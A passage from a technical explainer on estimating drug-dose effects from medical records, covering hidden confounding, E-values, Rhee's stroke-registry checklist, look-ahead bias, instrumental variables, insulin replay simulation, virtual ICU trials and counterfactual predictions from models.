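Another check is to run the method on a question that trials have already answered. Rhee, whose Korean stroke records appeared earlier, compared patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that causes clots, who did and didn't receive an anticoagulant. Anticoagulants prevent strokes in such patients, but after a doubly robust adjustment, the treated patients seemed to have a recurrence rate 1 percentage point higher (p = 0.019). Rhee attributes this to confounding by indication, since the treated patients had had worse strokes, and to a comparison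 group of only 527. If a dosing study gets a settled question wrong in this way, there is little reason to trust it on questions that trials haven't answered.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Some reasons for choosing a dose are missing from the records. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher assumes a strength for a missing reason's influence and calculates how much it could change the result.

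In the earlier example of 200 invented patients, weighting estimated that 70% would do well if everyone received the low dose. That estimate was based on the 80 mild patients who received it, of whom 72 did well, and the 20 severe patients who received it, of whom 10 did well. Suppose that something unrecorded, such as how the patient looked to the prescriber, could double or halve a patient's odds of getting the low dose.

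A severe patient has recorded odds of 1 to 4. Doubling them gives a chance of one in three and a weight of 3, while halving them gives a chance of one in nine and a weight of 9. The 20 weights must still add up to 100, because they represent all 100 severe patients. The most favourable arrangement gives a weight of 7 to each of the ten who did well and 3 to each of the others, so 70% do well. The least favourable arrangement swaps the two weights. The same calculation for mild patients leaves much less room:

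| Patients | Original weight | Possible weights | Share who would do well on the low dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.25 | 1.125 to 1.5 | 88% to 91% |
| Severe | 5 | 3 to 9 | 30% to 70% |
| All | | | 59% to 80.5% |

Under current practice 70% of patients did well, so with this much hidden confounding the comparison could favor either one. A factor of two is modest compared with the effect of recorded severity, which changes the odds of getting the low dose from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the severe patients, who seldom got the low dose, so hidden confounding does more damage where overlap is poor. *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis*, mentioned earlier, adapts this kind of analysis to continuous doses.

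The E-value condenses the exercise into one number. If one group does well $RR$ times as often as another, then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole difference. Suppose 80% of patients near the recommended dose woke comfortable, compared with 64% of the rest. The risk ratio is 1.25 and the E-value is 1.81. A trait that was about 1.8 times as common among patients near the recommended dose, and made comfort about 1.8 times as likely, could produce that difference without any effect of the dose. Anaesthetists would have to judge whether such a trait exists.

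### An E-value of 18 for a gain that disappeared

Rhee's study is a reason for caution about this number. Its 44,894 patients came from a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 hospitals, and all fell ill after guidelines changed in 2018. The programs chose anti-clotting and cholesterol-lowering drugs in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome was a disability score from 0 to 6 at three months, divided by six and reversed so that higher was better, with adjustments for death and for an excellent recovery.

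With that outcome, fitted Q-evaluation put the main program 0.0069 ahead of the doctors (p = 0.048). When the outcome included the penalty for worsening within 72 hours, the lead was 0.0101, with an E-value of 18.37. Taken literally, that E-value means only a very strong hidden confounder could have explained the lead. But this lead shrank to 0.0025 (confidence interval −0.002 to 0.007) once Rhee removed baseline prognosis from the outcome.

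Rhee's explanation is that E-values concern unrecorded factors, whereas this bias came from severity, which the registry records. If a fitted model attributes an effect of severity to treatment, assumptions about unrecorded factors do not address that error.

The arithmetic may be a second reason. An E-value is calculated from a risk ratio, but the lead is a difference between two average scores, so Rhee converted it with $RR = \exp(|V|/SE)$, where $V$ is the lead and $SE$ its standard error. The result depends on how precisely the lead was estimated as well as on its size. In the study, the same lead has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on whether the 15 repeated evaluations are treated as 3, 5 or 15 independent pieces of evidence. Rhee calls the conversion non-standard and says that it probably overstates the risk ratio.

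The usual approximation for a continuous outcome is $RR \approx \exp(0.91\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation. The lead is about 0.06 points on the disability scale, whose standard deviation was 1.7, so $d$ is about 0.036 and $RR$ about 1.03. The E-value is then about 1.2, so a weak hidden confounder could explain the lead. A better-calculated E-value would therefore have given reason to doubt the lead, though because of a different bias from the one Rhee identified.

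To locate the bias, Rhee corrected the two parts of the outcome separately. The figure for the upper right cell follows from the average effects that the study reports:

| | Early worsening as recorded | Early worsening, predicted part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disability as recorded | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Disability, predicted part removed | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

Correcting only the disability score made the program look worse than the doctors, by a statistically significant margin. The four estimates differ by more than the program's original lead, which is a better reason to doubt all of them than to prefer one of them. The lead also disappeared for disability after a year, in 35,744 patients, falling from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

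Subtracting predicted outcomes can also remove some of a drug's real benefit. About 90% of patients left hospital with a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and their recorded characteristics largely predicted who did. For someone almost certain to get a statin, the predicted outcome already includes the drug's benefit, so subtracting the prediction removes that benefit. Rhee tested this by adding known effects to simulated outcomes, and the correction removed about a quarter of the added effect, close to the 27% limit mentioned earlier. Both figures are for statins alone and assume that the drug helps everybody equally, so the loss could be larger for a choice among six options.

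When the simulated effect was zero, the method still estimated a benefit of 0.026 disability points, almost half the size of the disputed advantage. The prediction also explains only 70% of the variation in disability, and the outcome still reflects differences in severity that were not recorded.

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist of six steps:

| Step | What it asks for | Result in the stroke study |
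|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted Q-evaluation, and no reliance on the program's own estimates if they are at least twice as large | Own estimates at least 5 times as large |
| 2 | An effective sample size of at least 10% of patients | 0.21%, or about 94 patients |
| 3 | An E-value | 18.37 |
| 4 | A gain that survives removing baseline prognosis from the outcome | It did not survive |
| 5 | Agreement with methods that don't use reinforcement learning | They also found no meaningful gain |
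| 6 | Stable results in subgroups | Mixed |

The sixth step revealed a misleading correlation. Before the correction, hospitals whose doctors disagreed most with the program seemed to have the most to gain from it (correlation −0.495). After the correction, the correlation was −0.026. A company or hospital group could easily have built a sales pitch on the first figure.

Rhee notes that three widely cited studies, including the AI Clinician study, did not report the fitted Q-evaluation that step 1 requires. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has yet tested it on others. It has no step for the timing of measurements, for drugs prescribed but never taken, or for groups whom doctors undertreat.

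### Doses raised because earlier doses failed

When patients receive several doses, each response becomes a reason for the next dose. Statisticians call this time-varying confounding, and the usual adjustment can make it worse. Suppose 100 similar patients get 6 mg of morphine at the end of surgery and another 100 get 10 mg. After an hour, a nurse gives 4 mg more to everyone still in pain, which helps half of them:

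| First dose | Comfortable after an hour | Given 4 mg more | Comfortable after the extra dose | Comfortable in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mg | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 10 mg | 70 | 30 | 15 | 85 |

Of the 90 patients who got extra morphine, 45 ended up comfortable, compared with all 110 of those who got none, so extra morphine looks harmful even though it helped 45 people. The natural remedy is to compare only patients who were in the same state after an hour, but this hides the effect of the first dose. Half of the patients in pain at that point ended up comfortable whichever first dose they had received, and all of the others did, so the first dose looks irrelevant. Yet the higher first dose raised the final share of comfortable patients from 70% to 85%. The first dose works by reducing pain at one hour, so holding that pain constant removes the effect.

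The g-formula avoids both mistakes by following the order of events. For the strategy of giving 10 mg and then 4 mg more if needed, the researcher first estimates how many patients are in pain after an hour on 10 mg, which is 30%. The researcher then estimates how each group fares from there and combines the results as 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) applied the g-formula to monthly opioid doses over nearly two years after patients left hospital, to estimate whether anti-inflammatory painkillers reduced them. All the estimates of total opioid use pointed to a reduction, including one of 67 mg, with an interval from 161 mg less to 28 mg more.

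Fitted Q-evaluation and weights that build up over time also respect the order of events, but all these methods need the records to include the reason for each dose change. If the nurse responded to a grimace that nobody charted, the bias remains. In the stroke registry, the only new clinical measurement between the two decisions was stroke severity after 24 hours, and about 80% of patients had no record of it. The table also has no patients who stayed in pain and got no extra dose, so it can't support any estimate for a model that would withhold that dose.

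### Who gets measured, and what was really given

Recovery rooms don't score every patient's pain equally often. Staff in the new OPIAID cohort will score pain on arrival, before every opioid dose and at discharge, so a patient who needs three rescue doses will have five scores and one who needs none will have two. If a study uses each patient's worst score, the extra readings alone make the first patient look worse. With random variation of about 1.5 points between readings, the highest of five scores is on average 0.9 points above the highest of two, even if the underlying pain is the same.

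That is larger than many drug effects. In *Association of Intraoperative Opioid Administration With Postoperative Pain and Opioid Use*, an extra 100 µg of fentanyl was associated with a worst recovery-room pain score 0.49 points lower. Patients given more fentanyl also needed less opioid in the recovery room, so if nurses at that hospital scored pain before each dose, some of the reduction may come from having fewer readings. This bias favours models that recommend more opioid during surgery. Average scores can have the opposite bias, because a patient given rescue pain relief contributes several low readings after treatment. Using the arrival score, which every patient has, avoids both problems.

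The recording of side effects also depends on attention, since the OPIAID definition of slowed breathing relies partly on the nurse's suspicion. A nurse who knows that the patient got 14 mg will suspect the opioid sooner than one whose patient got 4 mg, which makes high doses look more dangerous than they are. Continuous monitoring with a fixed threshold would keep the nurse's knowledge of the dose from affecting which cases are counted.

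Missing outcomes can leave a program tested on patients with milder illness. Rhee had to exclude about 4,900 patients who had no three-month disability score. Their strokes were more severe, with an average severity of 6.8 on admission, compared with 4.0 for the patients who were included.

The recorded dose may be wrong, because records often contain what a doctor ordered and not what the patient received. An order might allow 10 mg of oral morphine every four hours as needed, up to 60 mg a day, and the patient might take 20 mg a day. If a study uses the orders, this patient's good recovery counts as evidence for 60 mg. A model that learns from such data can recommend 60 mg as a fixed daily dose, three times what the patient took. When most patients take about the same amount whatever dose is ordered, the dose-response curve also looks flat, so large differences between the model's dose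 and the clinician's seem harmless.

Rhee took treatments from discharge medication records and measured disability three months later, by which time some patients had surely stopped taking their drugs. That tends to shrink the differences between treatments. Dispensing records, like those in the study of anti-inflammatory drugs, are closer to what patients took, and the hospital's log of administered doses or the infusion pump's data are closer still. A team that has both orders and administration records for even a few hundred patients can measure how much the two differ and whether the difference depends on the dose.

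### Undertreatment that looks like low need

If doctors give one group of patients less pain relief than another with the same pain, a model trained on the doses learns to recommend less for the first group. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* examined more than 13,000 stays at one American academic hospital and adjusted for pain, illness and substance use disorders. After leaving out patients on methadone or buprenorphine, it found that Black patients received 19.3 fewer mg of morphine equivalents a day than White patients. The gap was 19.9 mg for Asian patients and 13.4 mg for Latino patients.

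These figures don't show which group got the right amount, and White patients may have received too much. Pain reports help to settle this. In *Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor*, Black women reported slightly more pain than White women, 1.83 against 1.77 on average, but were less likely to receive medication even after adjustment for pain scores, so lower need can't explain the gap. The gap varies a lot by setting, however. Among 300,048 older Americans with cancer, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non‐Pharmacologic Pain Management* found that Black patients were only about 4% less likely than White patients to receive any pain treatment within 90 days of diagnosis.

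A reference dose carries over some of the gap in dosing between groups, because it stays close to the administered dose. Suppose two groups both need 10 mg, and anaesthetists give 8 mg to one and 6 mg to the other. If the reference dose closes half the distance to the best dose, it is 9 mg for the first group and 8 mg for the second. A model that recommends 10 mg to everyone is then off by 1 mg for the first group and 2 mg for the second, so it scores worse for the patients it would help most. A model that recommends 9 mg to the first group and 8 mg to the second gets a perfect score.

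Estimating outcomes instead of doses avoids this problem, provided that staff ask everyone about pain equally often and record the answers accurately. If nurses under-record one group's pain, low doses will seem to suit that group. Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this, since hospital, language and insurance type can stand in for race. A better check is to compare patients' own pain reports across groups at the same dose. Researchers should also report the model's errors and estimated value for each group.

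### When the data contain the future

Programs that choose repeated doses usually need time divided into equal steps, so researchers cut each patient's stay into blocks, often of four hours in sepsis studies. They average the measurements and add up the doses in each block. If they pair a block's total dose with the averages from the same block, those averages include the effects of the dose.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 at noon. At half past twelve a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the rest of the four-hour block. The average from noon to four o'clock is 72.5, so the program learns that doctors give vasopressors to people with a pressure of 72.5. At the bedside at noon, the program would have only the reading of 55, because the later pressures wouldn't have been measured yet. The test set uses averages calculated the same way, so the program passes without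 being tested on the readings it would have at the bedside.

Researchers call this look-ahead bias. Tang and colleagues explored it in recent work cited in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026). The recommended fix is to describe the patient with measurements from the block before the dose, but Frost and colleagues found that this causes a different error. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 150 mg/dL all morning and jumps to 260 at one o'clock, and a nurse raises the insulin ten minutes later. If a new block starts at noon, the data pair the insulin increase with the morning's 150, so the jump to 260 looks like a result of the increase instead of the reason for it. In the records of intensive care patients on insulin infusions, this happened to more than 70% of the pairs of a glucose reading and the insulin change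 that followed it within the same block. Longer blocks made it more common. Averaging also hid many episodes of very high or low blood sugar.

Frost and colleagues tested whether the time step of the records matters, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients and irregular gaps between decisions. A trained program acted as the clinician and produced the records. They then trained three kinds of program on four versions of these records: the original, one resampled to every ten minutes, and two grouped into two-hour and four-hour blocks. Each program then treated the virtual patients. All the programs trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician, and some did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original records.

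Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that programs trained on blocks would get results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the clinician's, when in fact they were no better or worse. Its predictions were fairly accurate for programs trained with the original timings or with ten-minute steps, though few of the ten-minute programs beat the clinician. They had learned to expect a chance to correct the dose every ten minutes, and in the irregular setting that chance might not come for hours. The team's earlier *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reported a similar loss of performance in a simple game in which a program crosses a grid without touching lava.

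The simulation probably exaggerates the damage in one respect, because its virtual patients have only a few measurements, while real records contain other clues to the timing of events. But it spaced decisions at random, whereas real clinicians act when a patient gets worse, and losing that signal through resampling could do more harm. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of reinforcement learning from health records and found that 43 had resampled their data.

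Shorter blocks help to some extent. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found the best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours instead of the conventional four. Those results are also retrospective estimates, so they can't fully resolve doubts about such estimates. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural timing and using methods that allow for variable gaps. With any method, a team can list when each input became available and remove everything later than the decision. It can also rebuild the test set from raw, time-stamped records so that it no longer shares the training data's error.

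### Learning from clinicians who disagree

All the adjustments so far depend on knowing why a patient got a certain dose. Differences between clinicians can help when those reasons are unknown, because the dose may depend partly on who was on duty. Suppose the rota assigns similar patients to two anaesthetists. One gives 10 mg on average and her patients have an average pain score of 3.8, while the other gives 6 mg and his patients average 5. Dividing the 1.2-point difference in pain by the 4 mg difference in dose gives an estimated reduction of 0.3 points per milligram. Economists call the anaesthetist an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the dose but has no other link with the outcome.

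Clinicians vary widely in the doses they choose. Burns and colleagues found that American anaesthesiologists at the 95th percentile gave 3.3 times as much opioid, per kilogram and hour, as those at the 5th. In Denmark, Tran and colleagues found that nurse anaesthetists chose higher doses than doctors did. A calculation that uses these differences is valid only if patients reach clinicians more or less by chance and the clinicians differ in nothing else that affects recovery.

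The second condition is hard to meet. For knee replacements, Burns and colleagues found a 7.7-fold spread in opioid dose between anaesthesiologists, the widest of any operation. But knee patients with a nerve block received about half as much opioid as those given opioids alone. Much of the spread may therefore come from whether anaesthesiologists use blocks. If so, comparing their patients would make low opioid doses look more effective than they are, because the blocks relieved some of the pain. Abdominal surgery, with a 2.7-fold spread and less use for blocks, would make a cleaner comparison.

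Comparing hospitals is riskier still. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument. The rate strongly predicted whether a patient got the drug, but 10 of 28 patient characteristics also differed with it. Rhee concluded that the estimate, which also had a very wide confidence interval, had no causal meaning. Baumbach, Zaslansky and colleagues used a related design in *Early opioid administration and pain-related patient-reported outcomes on the first postoperative day*, comparing 111,693 patients across 392 surgical wards in Germany by how often each ward gave opioids early. This avoids bias from the choice of which patients on a ward get the drug, but not from differences between the patients on different wards.

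Even a valid comparison describes only patients whose dose would change with the clinician. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that common estimates also give extra weight to groups where the instrument shifts treatment most, and these groups need not be representative. In the guide's example, a lottery for American health insurance, three ways of weighting gave nearly the same answer. The groups may differ more with opioids. If every anaesthetist gives a frail 85-year-old 5 mg, the comparison contains no information about him.

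The method also needs many patients. If the anaesthetist accounts for about 12% of the variation in dose, the estimate needs roughly eight times as many patients to be as precise as one that uses all the variation. The result is an average effect per milligram, which can't give the value of a personalised rule. The method is most useful for testing the outcome model. If the model assumes that each milligram lowers pain by half a point and the comparison between anaesthetists gives a tenth of a point, the model's estimates for doses nobody chose deserve little trust until the team can explain the difference.

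## Can a simulation or a predicted response stand in for the missing outcome?

Most of the methods so far estimate the missing outcome from other patients. Another option is to take a model of how a drug acts, fit it to one person's record, and run it again with a different dose. Researchers have taken this furthest with insulin, because sensors record blood sugar every few minutes and pumps log every dose. A single patient can supply thousands of readings after hundreds of doses.

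### Replaying a day with a different dose

In replay simulation, diabetes researchers fit a model of blood sugar to a person's sensor readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, and then simulate the same period with a different treatment (Cappon, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2023, *ReplayBG*). Some versions also estimate the part of the readings that the model can't explain and add it back unchanged in the new simulation. That part might come from a walk, a miscounted meal or a stressful afternoon.

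Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes has a blood sugar of 120 mg/dL before lunch, eats 60 g of carbohydrate and takes 4 units of insulin. Three hours later she is at 190. In her fitted model, each gram of carbohydrate raises blood sugar by 4 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50, so the model predicts 120 + 240 − 200 = 160, which is 30 less than her actual reading. To simulate the same lunch with 5 units, we change the insulin and keep the difference of 30, which gives 120 + 240 − 250 + 30 = 140.

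If $f(d)$ is the model's prediction at dose $d$, the replayed outcome at another dose $d'$ is

$$\hat Y(d') = Y(d) + f(d') - f(d).$$

At the dose she took, the replay matches the record exactly, however bad the model is. If a unit really lowers her blood sugar by only 30 mg/dL, a model with that figure predicts 240 at that dose. Its remainder is −50, so it also reproduces the recorded 190, but at 5 units it gives 160 instead of the first model's 140. The gap between the two models is 20 mg/dL for one extra unit and 60 for three, so a replay becomes less reliable as the new dose moves away from the recorded one.

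*New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* simulates one participant's day with the lunchtime insulin cut to 50% or raised to 150%. Simulated blood sugar moved in the expected directions, and the differences had almost vanished after dinner. This is reassuring about the model's behaviour, but nobody knows what that participant's blood sugar would have been with the changed doses.

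### How far can the dose move?

Replay assumes that the remainder would have been the same at any dose. This is reasonable for a small change, since half a unit of insulin doesn't affect whether someone miscounted a meal. A larger change can alter what happens next. If extra insulin had taken the woman down to 60 mg/dL, she would probably have drunk some juice, and her body would have released stored sugar. The replay leaves out both unless someone adds them. Conversely, if she drank juice that day to treat a low, a replay with less insulin still includes the juice and predicts a high that would not have happened.

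In a thesis, Vettoretti showed that an early replay method works only within a limited range. The tests used the UVA/Padova simulator, a program that calculates how virtual people with type 1 diabetes respond to any dose. Replay accurately predicted the effect of changing basal insulin, the steady background dose, by 10%. When the change was 50%, it overestimated the time people's glucose would be too high or too low. It also underestimated how much a mealtime dose had to be reduced to prevent a low, so a patient who took the recommended dose could still go low. A later version, which fits each person's insulin sensitivity and meal absorption, kept the average error below 10% across a wider range of changes, again in virtual patients.

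There is also some evidence from real people. In *Optimization and Adaptation of Insulin Therapy Profiles in Type 1 Diabetes*, Villa Tamayo compared simulated and observed outcomes in a trial whose participants switched between two modes of an automated insulin pump. In the mode where users still announce meals, simulated time in the target range was 84.9%, against 84.3% observed. In the fully automatic mode, the figures were 76.6% and 77.4%. Time in range passed a test of equivalence, but time below range failed it, and low blood sugar is the harm that matters most when raising a dose.

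Villa Tamayo also found that only a few of the model's parameters, such as insulin sensitivity, could be identified consistently from real records. Those records had many doses per person, while the man who had his gallbladder out has one dose of morphine and a few pain scores. If each milligram lowers pain by $b$ points, his replayed score at 10 mg is $5 - 4b$, which is 3 if $b$ is 0.5 and 4.6 if $b$ is 0.1. We can't estimate $b$ from his record alone, so we have to use other patients' records, and any confounding in them carries over to the estimate.

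### Virtual trials in intensive care

Running a dosing rule on a set of fitted patients gives an estimate of the rule's value. Each simulated dose changes the next simulated reading, so the rule responds to the effects of its own doses. The endocrinologists who reviewed GLUCOSE's records could only imagine those effects. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) tested this kind of virtual trial using data from a real one, Glucontrol, which had randomised intensive care patients to a tight blood sugar target of 80–110 mg/dL or a looser one of 140–180 mg/dL. They had the records of 350 patients from one Belgian hospital and could use 211 of them.

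Their model describes how blood sugar $G$ changes over time:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -p_G G - S_I(t)\,G\,\frac{Q}{1+\alpha_G Q} + \frac{P(t)+EGP-CNS}{V_G}.$$

Here $Q$ is the insulin at work in the body, $P(t)$ is sugar arriving from food, $EGP$ is the body's own sugar production, $CNS$ is the brain's sugar consumption and $V_G$ is the volume through which the sugar spreads. The constant $p_G$ covers clearance that doesn't depend on insulin, and $\alpha_G$ makes the effect of insulin level off. $S_I(t)$ is the patient's insulin sensitivity. The team fitted a new value of it for every hour, kept those values fixed, and then ran the model with insulin doses set by a different protocol. Like the remainder, sensitivity includes whatever effect the illness was having on the patient, and the method assumes that effect would have been the same on any dose.

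The fitted model reproduced the readings with a median error below 0.25%, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the model had a free value every hour. When the team held sensitivity constant and predicted an hour ahead, the median error was 4.3% in the tight-target group and 2.8% in the other group. Both are below the sensor's error of 7–12%.

Next they simulated each protocol on the patients who had actually been treated under it, once with the measurement times in the records and once with those the protocol called for. Finally, they simulated each protocol on the other group's patients. These are the medians per patient, with blood sugar converted to mg/dL and insulin in units per hour:

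| | Tight target: blood sugar | Tight target: insulin | Looser target: blood sugar | Looser target: insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 115 | 1.4 | 149 | 0.6 |
| Same patients simulated, recorded measurement times | 112 | 1.8 | 151 | 0.5 |
| Same patients simulated, protocol's measurement times | 112 | 2.5 | 157 | 0.6 |
| Other group's patients simulated | 117 | 4.5 | 149 | 0.2 |

Simulations using patient data from one protocol predicted the median blood sugar under the other to within 2 mg/dL, but their insulin predictions were much worse, at about three times the real dose under the tight target and a third of it under the looser one. Chase and colleagues attribute most of the excess under the tight target to food, because the other group's patients received 2.6 times as much carbohydrate. Measurement frequency also contributed, since the protocol adjusts insulin at each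 reading and staff took only 52% of the readings it called for.

That explanation is plausible, but the table also shows why blood sugar is an easy test to pass here. The protocol keeps raising insulin until blood sugar reaches the target, so a virtual patient with half the correct insulin sensitivity would still end up near the target, on roughly double the insulin. Anyone using virtual patients to validate recommended doses should therefore check the doses as well as the blood sugar.

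The two groups were also less alike than would be expected after randomisation. Each started with 175 patients, but only 142 and 69 remained after the team removed those who never received insulin or had too little data. Patients on the looser target who still needed insulin may have been more resistant to it. However, the groups had similar insulin sensitivity, illness severity and starting blood sugar.

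Few virtual patients have been tested even this thoroughly. The review *Next-generation, personalised, model-based critical care medicine* calls swapping protocols between matched groups arguably the most rigorous test of such models, and found only two examples of it. *Improving glycemic control in critically ill patients* recommends both kinds of check before a new method is used on patients, but leaves the final judgment on safety to clinical trials.

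### Would this patient have done better?

The same idea can work without equations from physiology. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, trained neural networks on sepsis records and used them to look for better treatment in hindsight. Their model is structural, meaning that it gives an explicit formula for each outcome, including the part due to chance:

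$$s' = h(s,a) + \phi(s,a)\,u.$$

The patient's condition after four hours, $s'$, depends on the current condition, $s$, and the treatment, $a$. The function $h$ gives the expected result, $\phi$ gives the typical spread around it, and $u$ stands for everything else that happened to this patient in those hours.

Suppose a patient's organ failure score, where higher is worse, was 9. The model predicted 8 for the treatment he received, with a spread of 2, so $u$ must have been (9 − 8) / 2 = 0.5. For a higher dose, it predicts 7 with the same spread. Keeping $u$ at 0.5 gives 7 + 2 × 0.5 = 8, so the higher dose would have lowered his score by a point.

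Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez applied this to 15,992 patients, each with 10 to 20 four-hour steps and 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels at each step. For each patient, they searched for the treatment sequence with the lowest total organ failure score that differed from the one the patient received in at most three steps. With 12 steps there are more than three million such sequences, so they used a search method that can skip most of them and is still guaranteed to find the best one.

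The median improvement was 5%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that clinicians' choices were close to optimal for most patients. For 176 patients, about 1%, the improvement was at least 15%. The model predicted that one of these patients would have had a lower score throughout with more fluid early on and vasopressors in place of some of the later fluid. But the same model proposed and scored these sequences, so because of the winner's curse, some of the 176 may be the patients for whom its predictions are most wrong. Clinicians' choices may also look close to optimal because the search allowed only three changes.

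A more basic problem is that even unlimited records can't confirm such a claim about one patient. In a second model, luck could reverse with the dose, so that whatever made this man do worse than expected on his treatment would have made him do better than expected on the higher dose. His score would have been 7 − 2 × 0.5 = 6. If good and bad luck are equally common, both models predict the same distribution of outcomes at each dose, so they fit the records equally well. A randomised trial couldn't separate them either, because each patient still gets only one treatment at a time.

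Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge this problem for structural models in general. They avoid it by giving each measurement its own chance term, and prove that all such models that fit the data equally well agree about individual patients. The proof assumes that each measurement rises with its chance term whatever the treatment, so a patient who did worse than expected on one dose would also have done worse than expected on another. This assumption is often sensible but may not always hold.

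The two models give the same average outcome at each dose, so the choice between them doesn't affect the value of a dosing rule. Conclusions about individual patients are better suited to choosing records for clinicians to review, as Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose for patients with large improvements.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong effect of insulin

A model can also forecast recorded outcomes very well and still be wrong about average outcomes at doses that weren't given. Suppose a pump always gives $d = (G-100)/50$ units at blood sugar $G$, and that blood sugar a few hours later is really $G + 60 - 50d$, so each unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. Now consider a model that predicts $260 - G + 50d$, in which each unit raises it by 50. Someone at 200 mg/dL gets 2 units and someone at 150 gets 1, and both formulas give 160 for each of them. The wrong model's predictions are exactly right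 on every record the pump produces. But if the first person got 3 units instead of 2, their blood sugar would really fall to 110, while the wrong model predicts 210.

Real doses vary more than this, so a model has some chance of learning insulin's true effect, but doing so would improve its predictions only slightly. If doses typically differed from the formula by 0.1 units, a model that left out insulin would be off by only 5 mg/dL.

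Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, found this failure in several kinds of forecasting model. They first compared the models on real records from three trials in people with type 1 diabetes. A recurrent neural network, GRU, had the lowest average error half an hour ahead in two of the three, at 13.4 mg/dL in one of them. To test the effect of changing the insulin, they retrained the same kinds of model on the UVA/Padova simulator, with a standard controller choosing the doses. They then simulated pairs of episodes with the same virtual person, the same history and the same meals, but different insulin, and asked the models to predict the difference. They also had each model pick the best of nine mealtime doses:

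| Model | Right direction after two hours, basal insulin changed | Right direction after two hours, mealtime insulin changed | Picked the best of nine doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear model (ARIMAX) | 43% | 78% | 68% |
| GRU | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| iTransformer | 2% | 15% | 9% |
| Glimmer | 2% | 31% | 11% |

Guessing at random would pick the best dose 11% of the time. The three neural networks ranked the insulin options in almost exactly the reverse order. Namazi and Shakeri suggest that the networks learned to treat insulin as a sign of high blood sugar, because the controller gives more insulin when blood sugar is high. This is confounding by indication in a forecasting model. The linear model did best, but it still got the direction of a basal change wrong more often than right.

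The simulated controller may follow its rule more strictly than real patients do, which would make models more likely to take the shortcut. But Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, found a similar pattern in real records from 13 people in Manchester and 12 in an American dataset. They trained a separate neural network for each person, then raised the network's insulin input step by step and recorded how its two-hour prediction changed. A plain network had the lowest error when predicting five minutes ahead. At one and two hours, repeating the last reading had a lower error than every network, although that forecast can't respond to insulin.

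In Manchester, the plain network's predicted blood sugar fell by 2.0 mg/dL per unit of insulin. It fell by 5.2 in a version that was penalised during training for predicting that insulin raised blood sugar. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that this version tends to respond in the right direction. They trained it to do so, which makes passing the test a modest achievement. The response is still far too small. The Manchester participants' own correction factors averaged 32 mg/dL per unit, and the lowest was 14. Two hours is too short for insulin's full effect, but that can't plausibly explain a sixfold gap. A team can easily make this comparison with any dosing model by plotting its predicted response to the drug against an effect size established elsewhere.

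### What a simulator can test

Simulators are most useful for testing methods, because they supply the outcomes that records lack. In *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*, Zare, Zare and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts outcomes under planned treatments. Using simulators of cancer, HIV and warfarin treatment, they could compare its predictions with the true outcomes of treatments a simulated patient didn't get. On real intensive care records, they could check only its predictions for the treatments patients received.

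A good result on a simulator shows only that a method works if the simulator's rules are right. This was the difficulty with the ICU-Sepsis benchmark's assumptions about rarely recorded treatments. Even the best-established simulators have a limited official role. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. It did not replace trials in people.

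### Asking a language model for the missing result

Where there is no simulator, a language model can predict the response from general medical knowledge. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) did this for hospital patients given potassium or concentrated salt solution through a drip. For a patient who received 20 mEq of potassium, the researchers asked a language model what the blood potassium would have been three hours after an infusion of 40 mEq. The prompt contained the patient's condition before treatment and a passage from a clinical reference work on what affects potassium.

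They turned each predicted level $x$ into a score. A level inside the normal range, from $a$ to $b$, scores 1, and a lower one scores

$$R(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{a-x}{2.5}\Big)^2\right),$$

with a matching formula above the range. They added these predicted scores, which they call counterfactual annotations, to the real ones and fitted an outcome model to both. They then estimated the value of a dosing rule from that model in the usual way, except that the model now had examples of doses that patients didn't receive.

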